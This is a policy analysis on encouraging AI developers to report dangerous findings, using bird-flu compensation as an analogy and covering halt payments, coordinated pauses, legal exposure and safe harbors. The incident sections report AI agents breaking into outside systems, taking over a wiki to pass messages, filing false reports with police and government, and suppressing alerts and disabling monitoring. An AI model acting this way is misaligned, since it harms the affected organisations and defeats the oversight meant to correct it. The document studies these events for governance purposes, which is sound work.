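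The scheme is expensive. APHIS committed $1.811 billion to the outbreak from February 2022 to February 2025, including $1.195 billion in indemnity, according to the Congressional Research Service. On February 27, 2025, the government raised the rate for a laying hen from about $7 to $16.94 to help farmers restock faster (USDA, 2025). Egg producers had received more than $70 million at the higher rates by late June, according to USDA. APHIS now updates its rates every year, and when it announced those for 2026, it argued that clear and predictable payments support early reporting.

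It is unclear how many farmers would stay silent without compensation. A farmer loses relatively little by reporting bird flu, since most of an infected flock will die anyway, and the deaths are hard to hide. An AI developer would give up a working product and might have a good chance of keeping the finding secret. A payment large enough to get a poultry farmer to report could therefore be far too small for a developer.

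Dairy farming is a closer parallel to a halt, because the farmer loses production instead of the animals. Since July 2024, USDA has paid dairy farmers part of the value of the milk they lose when bird flu forces them to take cows out of production (AgriNews, *Expanded assistance for H5N1 dairy loss*, 2024). According to APHIS (2026), it had processed 989 applications and paid about $390.6 million by May 2026, which is roughly $395,000 per application. So the government can pay for lost output when a program allows it. But officials can value lost milk because it has a public price and they can estimate how much a cow would have produced.

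### Paying for reports without rewarding carelessness

Compensation can make people less careful. A farmer who expects full payment for a dead flock has less reason to spend money on keeping the virus out. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

During the avian influenza outbreak of 2014 and 2015, APHIS at first paid farmers in full whether or not they had a biosecurity plan. It has tightened the conditions three times since, according to the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024). In 2016, it began requiring larger farms to state that they had a plan and were following it, and in 2018 it added an audit of the paperwork every two years. By November 2024, the virus had still infected 67 commercial farms at least twice in the current outbreak, and 19 of them three or more times. APHIS had paid about $227 million in indemnity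 to farms with repeated infections.

The agency concluded that a good written plan showed little about what happened in the barns. Since December 31, 2024, a previously infected farm has had to pass an inspection, normally in person, before it restocks. It must then pass a video inspection every six months until its state is free of the disease. If it fails to do so, it cannot claim indemnity for the new birds. Farms in the outer part of the control area around an outbreak must also pass an audit before bringing in birds they want covered. If a farmer moves birds into the inner part and they become infected before the restrictions end, or within 14 days afterward, APHIS pays nothing for them.

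Repeated infections do not prove that a farm was careless. Wild birds were the main source of the virus in this outbreak, and APHIS concedes that a farm with a perfect plan can be infected again. The agency's best evidence for inspections is that previously infected farms that volunteered for an audit had no new infection in the following 180 days. Farms that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so this result may exaggerate the benefit of inspections.

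The government has kept the 2024 conditions and made the payments more generous. APHIS reopened the rule for public comment in March 2025, and there appears to be no final version yet (APHIS 2025). USDA also began offering free biosecurity assessments and up to 75 percent of the cost of fixing the most serious weaknesses found, so farmers can get help preventing an infection as well as payment after one.

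*Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard Is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2009) analyzes why a scheme like this is hard to design. The government can't see how much effort a farmer puts into biosecurity before an outbreak, or whether the herd is infected afterward. It wants to encourage both care and reporting, but a larger payment that makes reporting more attractive also reduces the farmer's loss from an infection, which weakens the incentive to prevent one.

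A single flat payment cannot solve both problems, so the government needs a second tool, such as an inspection, a penalty for hiding the disease, or a lower payment for farmers who took poor precautions. An AI authority would face the same difficulty and could make compensation depend on an inspection of the developer's safety practices before any finding. The history of the poultry scheme suggests that the authority should look at what the developer does, because a published safety framework, like a written biosecurity plan, may not be followed in practice.

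### What a halt costs an AI developer

Two pauses at OpenAI give some idea of how long a developer may need to stop. According to Axios, the company announced on August 18, 2026 that it would pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The government's halt of two Anthropic models in June lasted 18 days, so all three stoppages were over within three weeks.

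These are weak guides to the cost of a longer halt. OpenAI chose to pause, and it paused research work while still selling its existing models. Its engineers could also deal with the September problem by changing how they ran training. If a model could help someone design a dangerous virus, a repair might take far longer or be impossible.

Some of the cost of a halt would be fairly easy to measure. Accountants could estimate lost sales from earlier revenue and use the developer's records to find what it spent on idle computers and staff. The loss of an internal research tool is harder to value, although the developer could compare how much work its staff completed before and during the halt.

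A lost lead is much harder to price. To estimate its value, the authority would have to know when competitors would have released similar models, how many customers would have switched and whether they would have come back. Competitors keep their plans secret, and the halted developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate its loss. APHIS can look up a hen's value in a standard table, and a farmer who disagrees can get an independent appraisal. Frontier models have no comparable market, and each one loses value quickly as newer models appear.

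Compensation could still be large. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. A provisional order and one final order under the FRONTIER Act could together last 135 days, about four and a half months. One American company's lead over another is probably shorter than the national lead, so a halt of that length could erase it.

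### How much to pay

In the invented example, a developer saves an average of $510 million by hiding a finding that would lead to a halt. If the government paid that amount to developers that report, reporting would cost them $390 million after the payment, the same as hiding costs on average.

Only developers that report should receive the payment. If the government compensated every halted developer, one that hid its finding could also be paid when the finding came out. The payment would then have to be about $729 million to make reporting worthwhile. APHIS similarly pays only for live birds, so farmers who wait don't receive the same amount.

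The payment falls by $13 million for each percentage point added to the chance of detection, so inspectors who raised that chance from 30 to 50 percent would cut the payment from $510 million to $250 million. The authority should pay somewhat more than its own calculation suggests, because a developer may think detection is less likely than the authority does. A developer that put the chance at 25 percent would need $575 million.

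Many halts would need no payment. If the $900 million accumulates evenly over a year, the developer would accept a halt of up to about 70 days, as before. For a longer halt, the government would need to pay 70 percent of the developer's losses after the first 70 days. The 70 percent is the chance that a hidden finding would have stayed hidden.

| Length of halt | Cost to the developer ($ million) | Payment needed ($ million) |
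|---|---|---|
| 11 days, as in OpenAI's September pause | 27 | 0 |
| 45 days | 111 | 0 |
| 135 days | 333 | 113 |
| One year | 900 | 510 |

This works like an insurance policy with a deductible, where the policyholder also pays a share of the rest. The developer still loses 30 cents of every dollar after day 70, so it has a reason to repair the model quickly. But if customers leave for good in the first weeks, more of the loss comes early, and the payments would have to start sooner.

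A payment of exactly $510 million would not weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. Without the payment, a developer that found it had built a dangerous model would hide the finding and lose $390 million on average, and with the payment it would report the finding and lose the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell found this result for fines. It holds only while the payment is no larger than the advantage of hiding.

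The same $510 million payment would not encourage testing, which would still cost the developer $25.5 million on average. To remove that loss, the government would have to pay $765 million. But then a developer that built a dangerous model would lose only $135 million after reporting it, and would have less reason to avoid building one. Gramig and colleagues analyze this conflict in farming. Requiring the tests by law would be better, since the government could then keep the payment at $510 million and have inspectors check that the tests take place.

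### When a halt is worth the price

Paying a developer for a halt makes sense only if the halt is worth much more than the next milder restriction. In the example, if every developer reported its findings, a halt would avert $900 million more harm than staged access and cost the developer $750 million more, for a net gain of $150 million.

That sum excludes the payment because it only transfers money from taxpayers to the developer. But raising the money has a cost, since taxes discourage some work and investment. If that cost is 30 cents per dollar, raising $510 million costs the economy $153 million. This wipes out the gain, so an authority in this position might as well choose staged access.

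The result changes quickly as the danger grows. If the expected harm without restrictions were $20,000 million instead of $5,000 million, the halt would avert $3,600 million more than staged access. Subtracting the $750 million and the $153 million would leave a gain of about $2,700 million. Compensation is therefore worth considering for dangers that could cause mass casualties, but it is a poor use of money for moderate ones.

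These calculations leave out what legitimate users lose during a halt. Including those losses would make staged access look better. The calculations also count everything the developer loses as a loss to society, which exaggerates the cost of a halt if competitors pick up the developer's customers.

### Pausing competitors as well

Suppose $600 million of the developer's $900 million loss comes from falling behind competitors and only $300 million is the direct cost of stopping. If the government reimbursed only losses that the developer could document, it might pay just the $300 million, which would be $210 million too little to make the developer report. The government could instead prevent the $600 million loss by pausing all developers.

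In that case, a halt would cost the reporting developer $300 million. If the developer hid the finding and it came out anyway, everyone would pause, and the developer would also pay the $400 million penalty. Hiding the finding would cost it $210 million on average, so a payment of $90 million would be enough to make it report.

#### How a coordinated pause would work

The most detailed plan for pausing several companies after one of them finds a danger dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, describe five steps:

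1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, along with similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, studies the danger and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

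Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to organize pauses. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor and promise to obey it, or be required to pause by law. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising because it seems both useful and achievable. They think the law should eventually require pauses, since only a regulator could reliably enforce them.

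They also expect companies to resist. A pause could cost a developer millions or billions of dollars, and they think a developer might accept that risk only if it trusted the auditor and its main competitors took part. In a survey they cite, 93 percent of 51 experts wanted companies to pause after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts gave up nothing by agreeing, so their answers are little evidence of what a company would do with a product at stake.

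#### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to stop work together may break antitrust law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefits of a pause as a defense if they find the pause harms competition.

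They suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Each company could commit to pausing on its own, without discussing its plans with the others. An auditor could tell developers about a failed test, so they don't have to contact each other. Companies should also avoid sharing commercially sensitive information, fixing prices or output, or punishing a competitor that refuses to take part. They could ask the competition authorities for advice in advance. In other industries, governments have exempted cooperation on matters of public importance from competition law. A legally required pause should be much safer, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

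#### The cost to the rest of the industry

Pausing everyone reduces the payment, but it spreads the cost to companies that found nothing. If the reporting developer had four competitors and all five companies lost $300 million each, the industry would lose $1,500 million. When one developer halts alone, its competitors gain much of the $600 million it loses to them, so the lasting cost to the economy could be closer to $300 million, plus $153 million for raising the money to pay the developer.

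Pausing four safe models just to save the government a payment would therefore be wasteful. The case for pausing the other models is much stronger if they share the danger. If only one dangerous model were halted, its customers would move to another, and the halt would prevent little harm. The authority should test the competitors' models quickly and keep the pause in place only for those that fail. A developer with a safe model could then resume within days.

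Competitors that paused because of another developer's finding might also ask for compensation. A bill in Congress would similarly extend bird flu payments to all poultry producers in a control area, including those with healthy flocks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Paying these competitors would not produce more reports, but it might reduce opposition to the scheme.

Some developers could abuse a joint pause. Alaga and Schuett note that a company that had fallen behind might trigger one to catch up, while a leading company might trigger one to hold its competitors back. They recommend transparent tests whose results other researchers can check, and protection for employees who reveal manipulation. Competitors could also pressure a developer not to report a finding, since a joint pause would stop their work too.

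#### Foreign competitors

An American authority cannot pause companies in other countries. If $100 million of the reporting developer's competitive loss would be to foreign developers, a domestic pause would cost it $400 million and the payment would have to be $160 million. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, partly because Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American models and methods. On that estimate, a pause of a few weeks would give foreign competitors only a small advantage, but American companies could lose their lead during a long one.

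AI Futures Project also describes a cheaper way to pause the industry. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, and auditors inside the companies would check that they did. Companies would keep earning revenue but could not train new models. This approach would suit a finding about a model still in training. If the dangerous model were already on sale, its developer would have to withdraw it and could earn money only from older or safer models.

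### Who would pay

Taxpayers fund the poultry scheme, and they could fund payments to AI developers too. Congress would probably have to pass a law authorizing the payments, because the Constitution is unlikely to guarantee compensation to a halted developer.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. But the Supreme Court has often allowed governments to restrict or even destroy dangerous property without paying. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court upheld a Virginia order requiring landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, although the state had not paid for the value of the trees. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

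When a regulation is not automatically a taking, courts usually consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. A developer that lost $900 million could argue that its loss was severe. The government would reply that it was preventing serious harm. If the government had published its response schedule before the developer trained the model, it could also argue that the developer knew the risk when it invested. The developer would have a stronger claim if the government seized the model for its own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required compensation for the physical taking of part of a farmer's raisin crop.

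A constitutional right to compensation would also be a poor way to encourage reporting. Courts would base compensation on what a developer had lost, so a developer that hid its finding might collect as much as one that reported it. Congress could write a better rule that compensates only developers that report promptly and honestly.

The AI industry, rather than taxpayers, could pay the compensation. Every frontier developer would contribute to a fund each year, perhaps in proportion to its revenue. Because a developer would owe this contribution whether or not it reported anything, the contribution would not discourage reports. If the fund paid out $510 million once every five years, it would need about $102 million a year from the whole industry. Competitors often benefit when one developer halts, so charging them is somewhat fair.

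A compensation fund that developers pay into would be less stable than ordinary insurance because there are so few developers. Several might find the same danger within a few months, since they train their models in similar ways, and one large claim could use up years of contributions. The government would probably have to promise to lend the fund money if it ran out. Contributors should have no say in individual cases, because they could save money by persuading the authority not to order a halt, or gain an advantage by pressing for a competitor to be halted for a long time.

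### Objections to paying developers

Many people would find it unfair to give public money to a wealthy company for creating something dangerous. Poultry farmers attract more sympathy because wild birds usually bring the virus to their farms. A developer chose to train its model, and it would have kept the profits if nothing had gone wrong. An industry fund would partly answer this objection because the money would come from companies that profit from similar risks.

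The objection is weaker when the payment still leaves the developer with a large loss. In the example, a developer that reports still loses $390 million, so it does not profit from the danger. Whether the payment is acceptable depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have hidden a model capable of helping someone kill thousands of people, refusing on principle to pay could lead to deaths. But if it would have reported anyway, from conscience or because many employees knew, the public would have paid for a report it was going to get regardless. The authority cannot easily tell these cases apart.

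Moral hazard is a more practical difficulty. The calculation that a $510 million payment does not reward carelessness depends on the halt costing the developer $900 million. If a model has sold badly and a halt would cost only $300 million, a fixed payment of $510 million would give the developer a $210 million profit, and it might exaggerate a danger to get rid of the model. The government should therefore base the payment on audited revenue from before the finding and repeat the test before paying. Under the same formula, a developer that would lose $300 million would receive only $90 million.

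A developer could also rely on the payments to take risks it would otherwise avoid, such as training a model on dangerous biological data. The poultry rules suggest some protections. The government could refuse to pay a developer that had skipped required tests or ignored its own safety framework. After paying a developer once, it could require an inspection before covering the developer's next model, much as APHIS inspects an infected farm before the farm restocks. But if the conditions are too strict or vague, a developer may doubt that it will ever receive the money and still hide the finding. The government could reduce this doubt by inspecting developers regularly and confirming in advance that they qualify.

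Governments could also make smaller payments for prevention, modeled on USDA's offer to share the cost of biosecurity improvements. A grant could help a developer build safeguards before it needs them, which might make some halts unnecessary. Such grants would be hard to justify for the richest companies, which can already afford safeguards, but might help a smaller frontier developer.

Compensation for a halt also doesn't cover other losses that a report might cause. If the report would lead to $100 million in lawsuits, all of which the developer could avoid by staying silent, the payment would have to rise from $510 million to $610 million, and the government would in effect pay for the lawsuits too.

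## Limiting lawsuits and other costs that follow a report

A developer can lose more from the other consequences of a report than from the restriction. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and the complaint drew on reports that OpenAI had published. An authority that controls only the restriction cannot prevent a lawsuit like this.

In the invented example, the developer gains only $15 million on average by reporting a finding that leads to staged access. Even a modest lawsuit could therefore deter the developer from reporting, if it could avoid the lawsuit by hiding the finding.

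### Disclosures from July to October 2026

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know whose model was responsible. It had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and had told law enforcement.

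Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on other companies' services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. By July 24, AI executives were pressing for a fuller account, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on August 26.

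Other developers soon disclosed incidents of their own. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Meta disclosed a break-in the same week, becoming the third major developer to do so, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

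In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which dated from January.

OpenAI also told the Australian government that an agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

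Anthropic next disclosed incidents involving government websites. On October 7, it told Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The next day, it told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications. On October 9, it published a report on these and similar incidents.

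OpenAI kept publishing cases of agents misbehaving and had reached 19 by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). That month, OpenAI also disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

### What the companies faced afterward

Some of the consequences were mainly embarrassing. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologized and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

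Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Philadelphia police criticized a delay of roughly two months. The model sent the tip in July and Anthropic discovered it in late September, so most of that time passed before the company knew anything was wrong. If critics treat slow detection and slow reporting as the same failing, a company gets little credit for reporting quickly once it knows.

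Within a day of Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, accused the company of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems." It also demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The task force called this "not optional" but named no penalty for companies that stay silent. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces its full statement.

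Under the reporting condition, this demand could easily backfire, because it requires companies that report to make repairs and help prosecutors but does not definitely increase the penalty for concealment. Companies may still comply, because the June halt showed that the government can respond severely when it wants to. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for receiving reports. Another leader, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a developer would want to know whether its reports will reach him.

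OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

California went furthest when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, after announcing an investigation in September and serving a subpoena on September 30. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a later research report in which the company found more capable models harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

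California is seeking court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Counting 80 incidents once for each defendant would produce a total of $400,000, while counting a misleading promise once for each of a million users would produce a total of $5 billion. A developer that tried to estimate this cost before reporting could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

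The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI's published reports gave the state evidence of dangerous behavior, while the unpublished incidents supported the accusation of deception. A cautious lawyer could conclude either that a company should publish everything or that it should write down as little as possible.

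### Whether these costs reduced disclosure

Companies kept publishing as legal pressure grew. OpenAI released more cases after California served its subpoena, and Anthropic made its October disclosures when OpenAI was already under investigation. But California sued only after nearly all of these disclosures, so we can't tell from them how developers respond to a lawsuit. Companies might also have published despite the pressure for several reasons, most obviously that someone else would have revealed the incident.

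| Disclosure | Had anyone outside the company raised it first? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face | Yes, the victim, which did not know whose model was responsible |
| Anthropic on its first three break-ins | Apparently not |
| OpenAI on the German wiki | Yes, apparently in a report published on September 4 |
| Anthropic on the January break-in | Apparently not |
| OpenAI on the Australian portal | Apparently not |
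| Google on Gemini's three break-ins | Yes, a newspaper was asking about them |
| Anthropic on the visa applications and the false tip | Apparently not |

The risk of exposure explains OpenAI's July statement well, but Anthropic's disclosures less well. Hugging Face had a detailed log and had involved law enforcement, so investigators might well have traced the attack to OpenAI. Anthropic, according to SecurityWeek, found its first three break-ins after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. The State Department had not processed any of the visa applications, and a spam filter had stopped the false tip before detectives saw it, as Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports. Investigators might never have connected the applications or the tip with Anthropic.

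These are the best examples of a developer reporting when detection seemed unlikely. However, the October incidents did little harm, so Anthropic may have expected few consequences from reporting them. METR was also examining the company's earlier break-ins by then. Anthropic had found the January case while gathering material for METR, which shows how an outside investigation can uncover hidden incidents.

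Legal duties explain little of what happened in the United States. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Fischer and Presta find that no similar incident has clearly met it. The European rules may have had more influence, since OpenAI notified the AI Office. But it is unclear whether those rules required a report, because the incident caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding.

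Reputation probably mattered more. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted break-ins, people could reasonably suspect that other developers had similar incidents, much as Grossman's buyers suspect a seller who stays silent. Anthropic also filed in October to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides bad news from investors risks lawsuits from them as well. These reasons to disclose may weaken if the public loses interest or a company has no share sale planned.

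Even when costs don't keep a developer silent, they may affect how much it discloses and how soon. By California's count, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. Some of the others may have been trivial or still under review. The delays in telling Australia and the public about Gemini's break-ins could also be innocent, since a company needs time to establish the facts. But a company that expects a lawsuit has an extra reason to wait, because a plaintiff can use mistakes in an early disclosure against it. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

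### Confidential reports

Keeping a report confidential avoids exposing trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses and, at least for a time, protects the company's reputation. The authority must still be able to warn the people affected. In October, for example, Anthropic notified each agency involved but did not name them in its public report because some affected parties had asked it not to, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

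Confidentiality can also keep information from people who could use it. Arnold and Llerena object to state laws that restrict sharing what the state learns about internal use of models, because the federal government would usually take the lead on a threat to national security. They also point out that outside experts and competitors' employees, who could not have examined a secret report, asked many of the questions that helped people understand the Hugging Face breach.

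Existing arrangements tend to be secretive. The federal framework finalized in August included no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) finds it unclear how they use this agreement. An authority could instead keep the full report confidential while the developer fixes the failure, then publish a summary that explains it without the commercial details.

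Keeping reports confidential does little to reassure a developer that fears the government itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, reports could go to state attorneys general, one of whom is already suing OpenAI.

### Anonymous and combined reports

Removing company names from reports would protect the companies from lawsuits and bad publicity, but the authority would not know which model to restrict. A victim such as Hugging Face also could not have sought compensation, because it would not have known which developer was responsible.

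Anonymity is also hard to maintain with only a handful of frontier developers. A report that describes the type of test, the size of the model and the date would often reveal the company to anyone who follows the industry. Combining many reports into totals hides each company's identity better, but removes the detail that engineers at other companies need to prevent the same failure.

Anonymous reports are best suited to near misses, where nobody outside the company suffered harm. On October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for AI incidents during training and testing. Hoefer explains that these practices cover any case in which an agent significantly breaks through its operator's controls without instruction, whether or not it affects an outsider. They also cover near misses, which companies can share with the agencies. Even without company names, enough of these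 reports could show which controls fail repeatedly and which catch the problem.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) explains that reporting systems can take information from users and victims as well as developers. Reports from users and victims would still identify the company even if developers reported anonymously, so the authority would not depend entirely on what developers choose to reveal.

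### Limits on using a report in court

A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want this information. The new federal practices add to the problem by asking companies to analyze the root cause of each incident and write a report on what they learned.

A law can let a developer write frankly by keeping its report out of court. Congress did this for cyberattacks on essential services in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Under the act, nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report, and courts cannot admit as evidence the report or drafts written solely to prepare it. Plaintiffs can still obtain the company's ordinary records and question its staff. The act is a less encouraging model for speed, because four years after Congress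 passed it, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

A similar rule for AI would have slowed California's lawsuit without stopping it. The state could not have relied on a protected report to the government, but it could have used its subpoena to obtain logs and messages. It could also still have used OpenAI's public statements, as it should be able to, because a court cannot decide whether a company misled the public without comparing the company's promises with what it knew.

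This kind of protection works only if developers keep their ordinary records. If the law protected the report but let a developer delete its logs, victims could lose the only other proof of what happened. Governments could help prevent this by specifying which data frontier developers must preserve, as GovAI recommends.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether investigators can follow leads from a report. Suppose a developer reports that an agent disabled its monitoring on a certain date. If the law protects only the report itself, a prosecutor can demand the logs for that date and build the same case, so the developer gains little protection. If the law also protects everything investigators find by following the report, a developer could confess quickly to keep evidence of serious wrongdoing from being used against it. One compromise would be to bar penalties for honest mistakes that investigators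 find this way, but allow them for reckless conduct, deliberate concealment and harm to outsiders.

### Testing a safe harbor

A safe harbor is a legal promise not to use a good-faith report against the reporter in stated ways. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting, alongside stricter duties. Developers would have to report near misses and incidents from training and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases, and developers would have to make plans to fix what went wrong.

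Combining a safe harbor with wider reporting duties makes sense because developers with only a safe harbor would still be free to say nothing. The duties would also make developers write many more documents that plaintiffs could use against them, and without a safe harbor, that would give developers a reason to interpret the duties narrowly.

A limited promise could change a developer's decision. Suppose a finding leads to staged access and also exposes the developer to $40 million in lawsuits, $30 million of which depends on using the report as evidence.

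| | Cost of reporting ($ million) | Average cost of hiding ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | 150 + 40 = 190 | 0.3 × (150 + 400 + 40) = 177 | Hide |
| Safe harbor for the report only | 150 + 10 = 160 | 177 | Report |

Victims with other evidence keep claims worth $10 million. Like compensation for a halt, the promise must apply only to developers that report.

On these figures, a developer facing a halt would still lose $900 million by reporting, even if a safe harbor removed every lawsuit. A safe harbor is therefore better suited to findings that lead to mild or moderate restrictions, where the risk of a lawsuit is more likely to determine whether the developer reports.

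A pilot could begin with near misses and incidents that harmed no one outside the company, since protecting these takes the least away from victims. It could require a short notice within days of the discovery and a full report later. Arnold and Llerena suggest such a notice when a detailed report would interfere with repairs. Extending the safe harbor to honest errors in the first notice would give developers less reason to wait for a complete investigation, as OpenAI did before telling Australia.

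Kolt and colleagues propose a broader safe harbor that would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, they also suggest that each developer pay a bond when it joins and get it back in stages if it takes part in good faith. In the invented example, a $100 million bond that the developer would forfeit for hiding a finding raises the concealment penalty to $500 million and the reporting limit from about $171 million to $214 million. The effect would fade as the developer got its money back, unless it had to renew the bond.

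### The objection that immunity removes accountability

Critics can reasonably argue that a company should not escape the consequences of a break-in by reporting it first. Lawsuits compensate victims and give developers a reason to secure their tests. They matter more when regulators are weak. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, under one proposed framework for frontier AI, government evaluators could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. If a company could also avoid lawsuits by reporting, little would discourage carelessness.

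Fischer and Presta explain that the main American anti-hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks in without being told to, prosecutors may find nobody who meets that test. A broad immunity could then remove one of the few remaining ways to hold the developer responsible.

Protecting the report but not the conduct it describes answers much of this objection. Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in, using its own log of the attack, and California could still ask a court to order safer testing. The only change for the developer would be that it no longer had to fear its frank account of its mistakes becoming the main evidence against it.

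This distinction is weaker when an incident leaves no evidence outside the company. If an agent disables monitoring during an internal test, the report may be the only way outsiders learn of it. Keeping the report out of court could then, in practice, protect the conduct as well. That may be acceptable for an honest mistake that harmed nobody, because the authority might never have learned of it without that protection. It would be much harder to defend if managers had ordered staff to ignore the alerts.

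Recklessness should therefore fall outside any safe harbor, but it is difficult to define. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable." A developer's earlier reports can help prove such a claim, since each one shows that the company knew agents could escape their controls. A company that had reported nothing might look less reckless after the same accident. But if courts had to ignore earlier reports completely, a developer could repeatedly report the same failure without ever fixing it.

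One solution is to make the protection depend on repairs. The developer would agree on a plan and a deadline with the authority, and courts could not treat the report as evidence of recklessness if the developer completed the repairs on time. If the developer missed the deadline, a victim of the next incident could use the report to show what the company had known. GovAI recommends that authorities check whether developers carry out their plans, and these checks would provide evidence of whether the repairs were completed.

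A safe harbor also reassures a developer only if it binds everyone who might sue. The White House task force could promise not to punish developers for reporting, but it could not stop California's attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Congress could limit such lawsuits, though states would probably resist losing the power to protect their own residents. Congress could not bind the European Union or Australia, both of which responded to OpenAI's incidents.

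## Telling fewer incidents from fewer reports

If an authority tightens its restrictions and then receives fewer reports, the number alone doesn't show whether developers had fewer incidents or just reported fewer of them. A rise is just as ambiguous. OpenAI published six incidents at once in September 2026, but these were its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Because the company had changed what it published, the jump doesn't show that its agents had become worse.

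To interpret a change in the number of reports, an authority needs evidence that developers don't control. When the reports concern incidents, it can use incidents that victims, researchers and journalists find for themselves.

### Comparing two lists of incidents

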